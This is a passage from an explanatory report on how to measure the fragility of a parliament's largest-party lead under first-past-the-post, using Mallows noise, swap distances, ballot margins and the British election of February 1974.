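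The effect of a given value of φ depends on the number of parties in a district. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, prove that for any fixed φ below 1, the share of pairs that change order falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows. With three parties, φ = 0.5 produces 60% as many swaps as a completely random order would, compared with only 32% with ten parties.

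Fixing the expected number of swaps instead solves this problem. The noise level is the expected number of swaps divided by *m*(*m* − 1)/4, the average for a completely random order. At level 0 the order never changes, and at level 1 every order is equally likely. The 50%-winner threshold is the lowest noise level at which the original largest party stays largest less than half the time, so a low threshold means a fragile lead.

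A drawback of this correction is that it makes the winner more likely to lose a district where more parties ran. At noise level 0.1, the winner loses a three-party district about 7% of the time and a ten-party district about 21% of the time, even if the seven extra parties got only a handful of votes each.

### Finding the threshold

Boehmer and colleagues estimate the threshold by simulation:

1. Choose a noise level and find the matching φ by trial and error, since there is no simple formula for it.
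2. Replace the finishing order in every district with a random draw from the Mallows distribution around the original order.
3. Count first places to see which party now has the most seats.
4. Repeat this 500 times. The share of draws in which the original largest party still comes first is its estimated winning probability.
5. Do the same for every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and take the lowest level at which the probability is below 50%.

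An estimate from 500 draws has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers repeated some experiments with 4,000 draws, no threshold moved by more than one step. The steps are coarse, and each threshold is rounded up to the first level tested at which the party falls below 50%.

On a varied set of 800 artificial elections, thresholds based on 25% or 75% gave similar results to those based on 50%, with correlations typically between 0.85 and 0.95.

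Simulation is necessary because an exact calculation can be too slow. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, prove that it is #P-hard to count the elections at a given swap distance in which a candidate wins, even under plurality, although finding one such election is easy. (A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.) They show that a fast way to count these elections would also provide a fast way to count the sets of a given number of connected pairs in a network that share no members, which is known to be hard. Baumeister and Hogrebe (2020), in *Complexity of Election Evaluation and Probabilistic Robustness*, report the same difficulty for Mallows noise.

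The problem is hard only when there are both many parties and many districts. Baumeister and Hogrebe find that it is easy for a fixed number of voters, and *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* gives a fast exact method for a fixed number of candidates. For a parliament, one can add the districts one at a time and track the probability of every possible division of the seats. With three parties and 650 districts there are about 212,000 divisions, which a computer can easily handle, but with 12 parties there are more than 10²³.

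### Is plurality robust?

Earlier researchers had used swaps to compare voting rules and had reached opposite conclusions about plurality.

Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, asked how likely the winner is to stay the same in the worst possible election when two neighbouring candidates in a voter's ranking are swapped at random. Plurality is robust by this standard because only a swap of the top two candidates can matter, and a ranking of *m* candidates has *m* − 1 neighbouring pairs. With ten candidates, at least eight out of nine swaps are harmless. The Borda rule, which gives *m* − 1 points for a first place, *m* − 2 for a second and so on, is fragile because every swap changes the scores. In a bad enough case with ten candidates, only one swap in ten leaves the winner in place.

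In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind measured a winner's safety by the fewest swaps that could end its sole lead, which is the ballot margin with swaps in place of ballots. With *n* voters and *m* candidates, fewer than *n* well-chosen swaps are always enough to end a plurality winner's sole lead, while the safest Borda winner can survive roughly *nm*/2, so Borda is more robust by this measure. Their algorithm works much like the one for the ballot margin, dividing a fixed number of swaps among the voters one voter at a time.

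The disagreement arises because Procaccia and colleagues study very close elections, whereas Shiryaev and colleagues study landslides. Ordinary elections require an average measure, such as the 50%-winner threshold. Boehmer and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 paper, where they made a fixed number of random swaps instead of using the Mallows distribution. The two versions give almost identical thresholds for plurality, with a correlation of 0.99. In their artificial elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, those with a plurality lead of ten votes had thresholds anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. In one election, a candidate who had finished seventh became the most likely winner after about a tenth of all possible swaps, because many voters had ranked that candidate near the top.

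The 2022 paper compares five rules on artificial elections of the same size. The most robust winners came from Borda and Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their wins and losses in head-to-head contests. Bucklin came third. It adds voters' second choices if nobody has a majority of first choices, then their third choices, and so on. Instant-runoff voting came fourth and plurality last. When voters' rankings were completely random, the average threshold was around 0.2 for plurality and instant runoff and around 0.4 for the other three.

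Plurality copes badly with random changes in rankings for two reasons. The result doesn't show how many ballots rank a rival second, and the winner has the most first places to lose. Both reasons also apply to parliaments, because a seat total doesn't show whether a party's second places were close or distant, and the largest party has the most seats to lose.

### Town councils in Poland

In 2014, Polish towns with up to 100,000 inhabitants elected their councils by first-past-the-post. Boehmer and colleagues analysed 1,317 of these elections, which had 8.6 parties on average. They left out councils whose districts had fewer than three parties on average.

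Leaving aside the 124 ties, most leads were robust. The mean threshold was 0.78. Only 98 councils had a threshold below 0.5, and only seven had one below 0.2.

The seat lead was a poor guide to the threshold, with a correlation of 0.48. Two towns where the largest party led by one seat show why. In Ozorków, the largest party won five of the 15 districts and its main rival won four. The rival was the runner-up in four of the largest party's five districts, and swapping first and second place in any one of those four would put it ahead. The town's 15 finishing orders contain 87 pairs of neighbouring parties, so a single random swap has a 4 in 87 chance, or 4.6%, of doing this. At a noise level of 0.0025, which makes an average of 0.37 swaps across the town, the largest party lost in 2% of the draws. The threshold in Ozorków was 0.22.

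In Księżpol, the largest party won six seats to its rival's five, but its lead was very robust. The Borda scores, which also give points for second and third places, may explain why. The largest party had 66 points to its rival's 32, so the rival probably had little support outside the districts it won. In Ozorków, by contrast, the largest party had only 85 points to its rival's 119.

A lead of more than one seat can also be shaky. In Oświęcim the largest party led by ten seats to seven, but it lost in 1% of the draws when there were 2.3 swaps on average, and in 10% when there were nine.

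The method can also distinguish between ties. In many of the 124 tied councils, such as Kazimierz Biskupi, the leading parties' chances of winning fell at about the same rate as the noise increased. In many others, such as Jelcz-Laskowice, one party's chances fell much faster, which suggests that the other was closer to winning outright. Boehmer and colleagues propose this comparison as a possible way to break ties. It would be hard to defend to the losing party, because it would in effect give the other party an extra seat for finishing positions that earn nothing under the voting rule.

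### Why British elections look so safe

Boehmer and colleagues also studied 12 of the 13 British general elections from 1974 to 2019, each with 635 to 659 districts. The threshold was 0.9 or more in all but the two 1974 elections. The average seat lead was 118.

A threshold of 0.9 is plausible, even though finishing orders are almost random at that level, because the noise is independent from one district to the next and most of it cancels out over hundreds of districts. Suppose three parties contest 650 districts. A wins 370 with B second, B wins 280 with A second, and C is always third. At noise level 0.5, 36% of the seats change hands. A's expected lead over B falls from 90 seats to about 34, with a standard deviation of about 22, so A still comes first about 94% of the time. At 0.9, the original winner keeps a district only 39% of the time, compared with 33% by pure chance, but A still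 comes first about 60% of the time.

So a threshold of 0.9 is easy to reach in a large parliament, even without a large lead. If A wins 330 districts and B 320, with everything else the same, A loses its lead about a quarter of the time at a noise level of 0.1. As the noise increases, A's chance of winning falls very slowly towards 50%, and it is still just above 50% at 0.9. Judged by its threshold, this election looks as secure as a landslide. The full curve of winning probabilities is much more informative, and it would be better to report at least one early point on it, such as the chance of losing at a noise level of 0.1.

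### Racing drivers and later uses

For comparison, Boehmer and colleagues ran the same test on 38 seasons of Formula 1, from 1981 to 2018. They treated each race as a vote ranking the drivers, who score points for high finishes. The mean threshold was only 0.36, and it was below 0.1 in eight seasons.

In 2007 the Formula One champion had 110 points and two rivals had 109. He would have lost the title under 20 of the 357 possible single swaps in finishing order. With an average of five random swaps over the season, he lost it in 22% of simulations. A season has only 15 to 21 races, so random changes are less likely to cancel out than they are across the seats in the House of Commons.

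Equally narrow wins can differ in how easily small changes overturn them. The 1994 champion won by one point, having won eight of the 16 races, come second in two and been unplaced in six. Of the 12 single swaps that involved him, ten would have cost him the title, and with slightly more noise the runner-up became the more likely champion. The 2008 champion also won by one point, but he remained the most likely winner even after a great many swaps. The authors suggest that the 1994 title owed more to luck.

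Researchers have since used the approach on other problems. *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings* (2024) applies Mallows noise and a 50% threshold to stable matchings, which pair up two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, study committees chosen by voters who mark every candidate they approve of. They ask how likely the result is to change if a given number of approvals are added or removed at random. If the candidates with the most approvals win, this probability is easy to calculate exactly. If each voter instead has one point that is split equally among the candidates they approve of, calculating it is #P-hard, and a single extra approval can change every member of the committee. They also describe related work on participatory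 budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects to fund. None of this later work covers parliaments elected by district.

### The seven districts again

The seven-district example is small enough to calculate exactly. Each district has three parties, so two pairs finish next to each other, which gives 14 possible single swaps across the seven districts. Three of these end A's sole lead, because swapping A and B in D1, D2 or D3 leaves both parties with three seats. A keeps its sole lead after the other 11, and swapping the top two parties in D5 or D6 gives it a fifth seat.

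With Mallows noise in all seven districts, A's chances are as follows:

| Noise level | Average number of swaps | Winner keeps a given district | A has the sole lead | A leads or ties for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 93% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 85% | 71% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 3.15 | 78% | 63% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 71% | 57% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 64% | 51% | 68% |
| 1 | 10.5 | 33% | 27% | 40% |

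The threshold is about 0.52 if A must keep a sole lead, and just over 0.80 if a tie counts as a win, as it does for Boehmer and colleagues. On their scale, which moves in tenths, these thresholds would be 0.6 and 0.9. The Polish mean of 0.78 would probably be noticeably lower if the leader had to keep a sole lead. So would the figure for Ozorków, because a swap that left the two parties level would then count against the leader.

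A bigger problem is that the results don't depend on the vote margins. A won D1 by 12 votes and D2 by 2, but at noise level 0.2, B takes each of them 13% of the time. If A had won D1 by 90 votes, with B still second, B would take it just as often. With an even swing or chosen ballots, D2 is much easier than D1 to take from A.

Finishing-order noise measures whether the main rival is well placed in the right districts, which the seat lead does not show. The main objection to using it to measure how easily a small shift in votes changes the largest party is that it treats being second by one vote the same as being second by 20,000. The low correlation between thresholds and seat leads in Poland therefore doesn't show that thresholds are a better guide to fragility. Showing that would require comparing thresholds with vote margins, which Boehmer and colleagues do not do.

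### Putting the votes back in

Boehmer and colleagues accept that giving every swap the same probability may not fully reflect reality. They chose it because the model is simpler, and they point out that the data for a weighted version do not exist for some kinds of election. They suggest that in Formula 1, drivers who finished further apart should be less likely to swap places. The lack of data is a fair defence for some elections, but hardly for parliaments, since the finishing order in each district comes from published vote counts.

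A simple weighted version would add a random error to the gap between the top two parties in each district, and swap them if the error is large enough to reverse it. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four percentage points. In the example, the runner-up then wins with these probabilities:

| District | Margin | Runner-up wins |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 0.1% |
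| D2, D3 and D7 | 2 | 31% each |
| D4 | 6 | 7% |
| D5 and D6 | 30 and 20 | practically never |

A keeps its sole lead 47% of the time. Nearly all of the danger comes from D2 and D3, and D1 hardly matters.

This still treats the districts as independent, which is the other unrealistic feature of the original method. If the gap between A and B moved by the same random amount in every district, with the same standard deviation, A would lose D2 and D3 together or not at all, and would keep its lead 69% of the time. In this small example A is safer when the districts move together, because losing either of its two closest seats to B would end its lead, and independent errors give B two chances to win one. The opposite is true for a party with a large seat lead, as it is with errors in individual ballots.

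A realistic model needs both kinds of error. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) includes both, though for proportional elections. In each simulation, it multiplies every voter's weight by two random factors, one shared by all supporters of the same party and one specific to that voter. Both factors are drawn from bell curves centred on 1. With many voters, the individual factors average out, while the shared factors raise or lower a party's whole vote.

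In a parliament elected by district, one could multiply each party's votes in a district by two random factors, one shared across the country and one specific to that district, and see who wins. This would be similar to adding local deviations to a national swing. The finishing order would then be a result of the calculation instead of its starting point, and a party would be likely to overtake another only where their votes were close.

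## What ballots that record only a first choice leave unknown

Published counts are enough to bring vote margins back into the calculation, but they don't show which party each voter would have put second or third. A party with no candidate in a district also has no place in the finishing order there, and the counts don't show how it would have done.

### Hidden second choices

The two 99-seat parliaments described earlier are based on a pair of elections by Boehmer and colleagues. In both, 99 voters rank the parties, and *a* leads *b* by 50 first choices to 49. In one, *a*'s voters all rank *b* second, so *b* wins if one of them swaps the two parties. In the other, they all rank *b* last, so with ten parties, one of those voters would have to move *b* up nine places to give it another first choice.

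The contrast is this large only if every swap must move *b* up a voter's ranking. Boehmer and colleagues treat this restricted kind of change separately in their 2020 paper. If voters may swap any two neighbouring parties in their rankings, two swaps are always enough. Two of *a*'s voters can each move their second choice, whatever it is, to first place, which leaves *a* with 48 votes and *b* with at least 49.

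District D3 of the seven-district example, where A has 41 votes, B 39 and C 20, works the same way. If every swap has to lift B, the number B needs depends on rankings that nobody recorded:

- Two swaps are enough if at least two of A's voters put B second.
- Three are enough if all of A's voters put C second but C's voters put B second. Three of C's voters then give B 42 votes to A's 41.
- It takes four if none of A's or C's voters put B second. Two of A's voters must then each lift B from last place.

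So the count gives a range of two to four. If swaps may also promote C, the range narrows to two to three, because three of A's voters can switch to C, leaving A with 38.

Suppose a district has *m* parties (at least three) and a margin of *d* votes, and let *k* = floor(*d*/2) + 1 be the smallest number of ballots that could change the winner. If every swap must lift the runner-up, changing the winner takes between *k* and *k*(*m* − 1) swaps. If any neighbouring parties may swap, it takes between *k* and *d* + 1, provided no third party is close enough to win instead. With a margin of 522 votes, as in Kitchener—Conestoga, and six parties, the ranges are 262 to 1,310 swaps and 262 to 523 swaps.

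In a real district, the true number is probably at the bottom of the range. This is the case whenever at least *k* of the winner's voters put the runner-up second, and 262 voters are only about 1% of a winner's 25,000.

The effect of random swaps, however, depends on how many voters hold each ranking. Suppose that a share *s* of the voters in D3, chosen at random, swap their top two choices. If A's and C's voters all put B second and B's voters put C second, A falls to 41 − 41*s* votes on average and B rises to 39 + 22*s*. B is then ahead once *s* passes 2/63, or 3.2%. If A's voters put C second and everyone else puts A second, the same swaps increase A's lead from 2 votes to 2 + 57*s*. In a district with these percentages and 45,000 voters, random swaps on 4% of the ballots would almost certainly give B the seat in the first case and almost never in the second.

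### Possible and necessary winners

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang introduced a way to describe results that depend on missing preferences. A necessary winner is a candidate who wins however the voters' rankings are completed, and a possible winner is a candidate who wins for at least one way of completing them.

The possible winners depend on the voting rule. Under first-past-the-post, A is the necessary winner of D3, because lower choices don't count. Under instant-runoff voting, the same first choices leave both A and B as possible winners. C is eliminated first, and B wins if it is the next choice on at least 12 of C's 20 ballots. Under the Borda rule, all three are possible winners. If all of A's and B's voters rank C second, C wins with 120 points.

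Lang (2020), in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, points out that a winner who is safe against a limited number of swaps resembles a necessary winner. In D3, if a swap can exchange any two neighbouring parties in a voter's ranking, A is safe against one swap whatever the hidden rankings are. Three well-chosen swaps always defeat A, but two are enough only if at least one of A's voters put B second.

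Konczak and Lang proposed a shortcut for finding the possible winners, but it can include candidates who cannot win. It applies to rules that give points for each position, including plurality. It calculates the lowest and highest score that each candidate could get, and counts a candidate as a possible winner if their highest score at least equals every other candidate's lowest. Suppose that *x* has one certain vote, and that four other ballots could each go to either *y* or *z*. The lowest score for both *y* and *z* is zero, so *x* passes the test. But either *y* or *z* must get at least two of the four votes, so *x* cannot win.

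*Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) found a mistake in the proof behind this shortcut. It showed that finding possible winners under the Borda rule is NP-complete, even when each voter leaves only a few pairs of candidates unranked. Finding necessary winners is easy under Borda, and both problems are easy under plurality. The hardness results apply when the number of candidates can grow without limit, so in a district with half a dozen candidates the obstacle is missing data rather than computing time.

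### Parties that did not stand

A top-truncated ranking lists a voter's favourite candidates and places everyone else below them. Boehmer and colleagues treat a district's finishing order as a top-truncated ranking if some parties had no candidate there, and their random swaps never add a missing party. To add one, they would have to assume how likely it was to finish in each place, and they see no good basis for that assumption.

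Lang distinguishes truncated rankings from incomplete lists, such as a ranking of only the films somebody has seen. An unseen film could belong anywhere in the list, including at the top. A party that did not stand is more like an unseen film, since it might have won. Treating it that way would not be very informative, though, because almost every candidate is a possible winner with such lists. Leaving missing parties out is reasonable for the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, but harder to defend for a party that stood aside to help an ally.

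This choice can make a lead look extremely fragile. In an example by Boehmer and colleagues, party *c* is the only party in *x* districts, while *d* comes first and *c* second in *x* + 1 others. Party *d* leads by one seat, but swaps are possible only in its own districts, and a single swap puts *c* ahead. With *x* = 20 and a noise level of 0.1, each of *d*'s districts has a 5% chance of going to *c*, and *d* keeps its lead only 34% of the time. If *d* had stood in *c*'s 20 districts and come second there, it would keep its lead 64% of the time.

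Conversely, a party that runs unopposed in more than half of the districts stays in first place at any noise level, however badly it might do against an opponent.

A new party that enters a race can change the winner without winning. Lang gives an example with 12 voters, of whom five vote for *a*, four for *b* and three for *c*. If a new candidate takes two votes from *a*, *b* wins with four.

A party's withdrawal can change the result in far more seats than the party won. In *Spoiler Susceptibility in Party Elections*, whose current version covers Britain's 2024 election, Boratyn, Słomczyński and colleagues (2022) estimate what might have happened without Reform UK, assuming that two-thirds of its voters would have chosen the Conservatives and the rest would have stayed at home. Under that assumption, 122 seats change hands, although Reform won only five. Labour remains the largest party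 but loses its majority, falling from 63% of the seats to 48%, while the Conservatives rise from 19% to 37%. Labour's lead shrinks from 290 seats to about 68.

The two-thirds figure is only an illustration, as Boratyn and colleagues say. Because each ballot records only one choice, there are infinitely many ways to share out Reform's votes when the party is removed. If voters had ranked the parties, there would be only one way to remove Reform, by deleting it from every ballot.

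### Who moved between elections

Totals from two elections do not show how many people changed their vote. Suppose that the same 100 people vote in D3 again, and that A falls from 41 votes to 39 while B rises from 39 to 41. Here are two of the many possible explanations, with the numbers for each separated by a slash:

| Vote in first election | A in second | B in second | C in second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
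| A | 39 / 29 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 41 |
| B | 0 / 0 | 39 / 29 | 0 / 10 | 39 |
| C | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 10 | 20 |
| Total | 39 | 41 | 20 | 100 |

The ballots don't show whether two people changed their vote or 32 did. This matters when judging how secure a lead is, because if a third of voters change their vote from one election to the next, the net shift could easily be larger next time.

Ecological inference estimates what individuals did from totals for groups. Pavía and Forcina (2026) explain in *A new method of Ecological Inference based on the Cressie–Read power divergence* that the totals alone do not determine how many voters moved from one party to another, even when more voters are counted. Their method, like many others, assumes that voters of each party move at the same rates at every polling station.

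An example with two parties and two equally large polling stations shows how much estimates of vote switching depend on this assumption. Suppose party A falls from 60% to 58% at one station and rises from 40% to 42% at the other. If each party's voters switched at the same rate at both stations, then 10% of each party's voters must have switched to the other party. If the rates can differ between stations, it is also possible that only 2% of the voters at each station switched, all of them away from the locally stronger party.

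Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this kind of assumption untestable in ordinary use. They checked the resulting estimates against anonymous records of individual American ballots from 2020, which show each voter's choices for both president and the House. In 63 House districts, 5.2% of people who voted for a major party's presidential candidate chose the other party for the House. The estimation methods they tried tended to underestimate this share, typically by two to three percentage points.

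In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican candidate for the House. A straight line fitted to the precinct totals gives estimates of 9% for Biden's voters and an impossible 102% for Donald Trump's. These estimates are wrong because voters split their ballots least in precincts where their own party dominates, and those precincts have the most influence on the fitted line.

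Plescia and De Sio (2017), in *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, saw no reason to expect such a pattern in New Zealand and Scotland, where officials had published how each party's voters split their two votes. The American ballots show that this kind of assumption can be wrong even when it is plausible.

Wide intervals are more trustworthy than single estimates. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) describes intervals that account for every possible arrangement of the unknown votes. For New Zealand's 1996 election, its 95% intervals contained the true share of split votes in 95.5% of districts. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends routinely calculating how much an unmeasured difference between places could change the answer.

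### First choices that are not favourites

The one choice on a ballot may not be the voter's favourite. In D4, A has 38 votes, C has 32 and B has 30. Suppose 12 of C's voters prefer B but think only C can beat A. If they come to believe B has the better chance and switch, B wins with 42 votes to A's 38 and C's 20, though nobody's opinion of the parties has changed. The 12 ballots that moved are more than twice the five B would have needed from A's voters.

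Tactical voters may well move together. Suppose a voter values a win for B at 1, a win for C at *u* and a win for A at 0. If *p* is the chance that one extra vote lets B beat A, and *q* is the chance that it lets C beat A, then a vote for B is worth *p* and a vote for C is worth *uq*, ignoring close races between B and C. The voter therefore switches from C to B when *p*/*q* rises above *u*. If many voters have a *u* of about 0.8, a poll that raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could switch nearly all of them to B. Such a shift would be almost impossible in a model where ballots change independently.

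Some evidence suggests that voters coordinate like this. In *The Runner-Up Effect*, Anagol and Fujiwara (2016) studied first-past-the-post elections in Brazil, India and Canada. Candidates who narrowly came second were substantially more likely to run in, and win, a later election than those who narrowly came third. Coming third rather than fourth made no difference. Anagol and Fujiwara think the most likely explanation is that voters use second place as a signal of whom to rally behind. The two-vote gap between C and B in D4 could therefore matter at the next election, although it had no effect on who won this one.

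This evidence may not extend to the contest between a country's largest parties. Khalil, Oak and Ponnusamy (2024) find in *The heterogeneous role of party affiliation in the runner-up effect* that only runners-up without a major party's backing benefit from finishing second. Supporters of major parties probably have other ways of knowing who can win.

### Which measures need more than totals

Most of the measures covered so far use no data except the first-choice totals in each district, but some of them also rely on an assumption that can't be tested with those totals.

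| Measure | Are district totals enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot margin | Yes | Nothing |
| Uniform swing | Yes | A choice of which parties gain and lose |
| Ballot noise | Yes | An error rate and a rule for where wrong ballots go |
| Finishing-order noise | Yes | A rule for parties that did not stand |
| Fewest swaps in voters' rankings | Only for a range | Second choices, and sometimes lower ones |
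| Random swaps in voters' rankings | No | The number of voters with each ranking |
| Withdrawal of a party | No | Its voters' next choices, including staying at home |
| Change in tactical voting | No | Voters' favourites and their beliefs about who can win |

The Mallows method treats each district as a single voter, so its results do not show how the people in a district would rank the parties.

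### Where the missing choices could come from

The cheapest way to learn voters' second choices is to ask for them in a survey. This works fairly well for a whole country but badly for single districts, since a survey of 2,000 people reaches about three in each British constituency. A pollster would need about 1,000 of a party's voters in one district to estimate, within three percentage points, the share who put a given rival second. Researchers can use statistical models to estimate second choices in each district from national data, but only by assuming that similar people have similar second choices wherever they live. This is much like the assumption that fails in ecological inference.

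Survey answers can be missing or inaccurate. Pavía and Forcina mention people who don't respond, forget how they voted, or don't want to admit to behaviour that looks inconsistent. Some voters have no second choice to report. Konczak and Lang distinguish people whose full ranking is unknown from those who refuse to compare some of the candidates, and filling in a ranking makes sense only for the first group. Researchers also have to ask about favourites separately from votes, or they will record a tactical voter's second-favourite party as the favourite.

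Ranked ballots from places that use them are much better evidence, because they are real votes and cover every district. They can show dangers that don't appear in the final totals, as they did in Lismore in New South Wales. But they are a doubtful substitute for rankings by voters in Britain or Canada. The parties are different, and people who can rank candidates have less reason to vote tactically, so even their first choices might change under first-past-the-post. Some voters also rank only one or two candidates.

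Even with complete rankings, the margin can be hard to calculate. For the single transferable vote, which elects several members per district from ranked ballots, researchers often can find only a lower bound, a number of ballots that the true margin can't be below. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) improves these bounds, but some calculations still reached a three-hour time limit.

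Boehmer and colleagues suggest collecting full rankings from voters at polling stations, though there are no results yet. People would answer just after voting, which would avoid the problem of memory, but the survey would miss postal voters and anyone who refused to take part. It would also be expensive. Interviewing 1,000 Liberal voters in each of the 13 districts that made up the ballot margin in Canada's 2025 election would have taken 13,000 interviews, and nobody knew beforehand which districts those would be.

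Researchers could reduce the work by asking voters for fewer choices. Lang describes a procedure that collects everyone's first choice, then everyone's second, and stops as soon as there is a necessary winner. For first-past-the-post, second choices would supply most of the missing information, because a single swap can change a district's result only if it exchanges a voter's first and second choices.

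## The British election of February 1974 under each measure

Edward Heath, Britain's Conservative prime minister, called an election for 28 February 1974 during a miners' strike. Labour won 301 of the 635 seats and the Conservatives 297, so neither reached the 318 needed for a majority.

The Conservatives won more votes than Labour. Election Polling, a website that lists British results, gives them 11,834,346 votes (37.77%) to Labour's 11,641,143 (37.15%). *February 1974 United Kingdom general election* gives 11,872,180 and 11,645,616. Most of the difference between the sources seems to come from the Speaker of the House of Commons, a former Conservative minister who received about 38,000 votes. Election Polling lists him separately and so gives the Conservatives 296 seats. In both counts, the Conservatives led by about 200,000 votes, or 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

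### Sixty-five ballots

Labour's seat lead was four. Two direct flips would have produced a tie at 299 seats each, and three would have put the Conservatives ahead. The two cheapest flips, Sowerby and Stockport North, required 160 switched ballots, but there was a cheaper route through third parties. The district counts come from UK Parliament's *February 1974 General Election*:

| District | Winner | Runner-up | Ballots to switch | Cut in Labour's lead |
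|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmarthen | Labour, 17,165 | Plaid Cymru, 17,162 | 2 | 1 |
| Bodmin | Liberal, 20,283 | Conservative, 20,274 | 5 | 1 |
| Sowerby | Labour, 14,492 | Conservative, 14,377 | 58 | 2 |
| Stockport North | Labour, 16,948 | Conservative, 16,745 | 102 | 2 |

The first three changes together take 65 ballots and leave the two parties level. Fewer ballots would not be enough, because any two of these changes leave Labour ahead and every other useful change takes more than 65 ballots by itself. The ballot margin was therefore 65, or about one vote in 480,000. It was 3,657 in the 2024 US House election and 5,476 in Canada in 2025.

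Putting the Conservatives ahead would have taken 162 ballots, in Carmarthen, Sowerby and Stockport North, for a result of 299 to 298. Three direct flips would have taken at least 288. (If the Speaker doesn't count as a Conservative, a tie takes 162 ballots and a Conservative lead takes 167.)

A Labour majority was much further away than a change in the largest party. Labour needed 17 more seats, and reversing even the 17 narrowest results available to it would have taken 4,283 ballots. In Canada in 2025, by contrast, a majority was 31 ballots away and first place was safe by thousands.

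A uniform swing from Labour to the Conservatives gives Carmarthen to Plaid Cymru and Bodmin to the Conservatives almost immediately. At just over 0.14 points, the Conservatives also take Sowerby from Labour, which ties the two parties. At just under 0.24 points, they take Stockport North and lead by 300 seats to 298. A swing of 0.14 points amounts to about 44,000 voters across Great Britain, which is nearly 700 times the ballot margin but still too small for any opinion poll to detect.

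Random counting errors were a much smaller danger. If counters had misrecorded 1% of all ballots at random, about 313,000, Carmarthen would have changed hands 47% of the time, Bodmin 42% and Sowerby only 0.2%. A tie required all three seats to change hands and the Conservatives to keep Peterborough, which they had won by 22 votes. The chance of this was about one in 3,000. These estimates treat each close seat as a contest between its top two candidates.

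### A lead that random swaps wear away

The February 1974 election was by far the most fragile of the 12 British elections in Boehmer and colleagues' finishing-order test. Its 50%-winner threshold was 0.07, compared with 0.9 or more for all the others except October 1974.

| Noise level | Average number of swaps | Chance that Labour loses first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 3.2 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 12.7 | 11.7% |
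| 0.07 | 88.7 | just over 50% |

A tie counts as a win for Labour here, so the difference in seats had to shift by at least five in the Conservatives' favour. With an average of three swaps across 635 districts, that could happen only when the actual number of swaps, or their effect, was unusually large.

The four-seat lead alone does not explain so low a threshold. In the earlier example, where one party won 330 districts and its rival 320, the leader's chance was still just above 50% at a noise level of 0.9, but those two parties always finished second to each other. In February 1974 the Liberals won six million votes and came second in a record number of seats (Stockley, 2014, *1974 Remembered*). According to UK Parliament's figures, the Conservatives won Howden, with the Liberals second and Labour third, while Labour won East Huddersfield, with the Conservatives second. Swapping the top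 two parties in East Huddersfield moves a seat from Labour to the Conservatives, whereas swapping them in Howden takes a seat from the Conservatives without giving Labour one.

Suppose the Conservatives came second in all 301 Labour seats, while the Liberals came second in 100 of the 297 Conservative seats and Labour in the rest. If every runner-up has a 5% chance of winning, Labour's lead shrinks on average by 30 seats from its own losses and grows by about 25 from Conservative losses. The net reduction of about five seats is enough to eliminate Labour's lead of four.

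The Borda scores, which count every place in a district's finishing order, also favour the Conservatives. The party gains two points on Labour in Howden and loses one in East Huddersfield. Nationally, it finished 95 points ahead even though Labour had four more first places, so it must have done better in the lower places. This slight advantage of 0.15 of a place per district does not reflect the size of vote margins. The Liberals were 6,211 votes behind in Howden, and the Conservatives were 7,304 behind in East Huddersfield. Neither winner was close to losing, yet the threshold of 0.07 depends on hundreds of seats like these as much as on Sowerby.

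### Did the close result sink the coalition talks?

The coalition talks that failed were between the Conservatives and the Liberals, according to ARK, a Northern Irish social and political archive. Labour then formed a minority government alone. This history doesn't fit very well with Boehmer and colleagues' suggestion that the talks may have failed because Labour's victory was so fragile.

The close result more plausibly explains why the talks happened at all. On the evening after the election, with some seats still to declare, Heath told his cabinet that Labour could not get more than 301 seats and that the Conservatives might get as many as 299, according to the minutes in the History of Government blog's *Hung parliament February 1974* (2014). His party had won the most votes and might finish only two seats behind, so he had some reason to try to stay in office.

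The Conservatives and the 14 Liberals had 311 seats, seven short of a majority, so Heath also needed the Ulster Unionists, as Stockley points out. If 162 ballots had gone the other way and made the Conservatives the largest party, they and the Liberals would have had 313 seats, still five short. The two parties also disagreed about electoral reform, which mattered a great deal to the Liberals, who had won 19% of the votes but 2% of the seats. Heath's main obstacle therefore seems to have been the lack of a majority rather than his narrow failure to finish first.

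First place also depended on which MPs counted as Conservatives. Ulster Unionist MPs used to sit with the Conservatives at Westminster but had stopped by 1974. If the seven Ulster Unionist Party MPs had still done so, the Conservatives would have come first with 304 seats, even with the same votes.

### October 1974

Wilson, the new Labour prime minister, called another election for October. Labour won 319 seats, one more than it needed for a majority, and the Conservatives 277 (again counting the Speaker). Its first place was now much safer by every measure:

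| Measure | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Seat lead | 4 | 42 |
| Ballot margin | 65 | at least 5,851 |
| Uniform swing that ends the lead | just over 0.14 points | about 1.7 points |
| 50%-winner threshold | 0.07 | 0.5 |

The figure of 5,851 is a lower bound calculated from the district margins published on Election Polling. It assumes that the Conservatives came second wherever that would have helped them most. In the finishing-order test, Labour's chance of staying first fell below 99% only at a noise level of 0.1.

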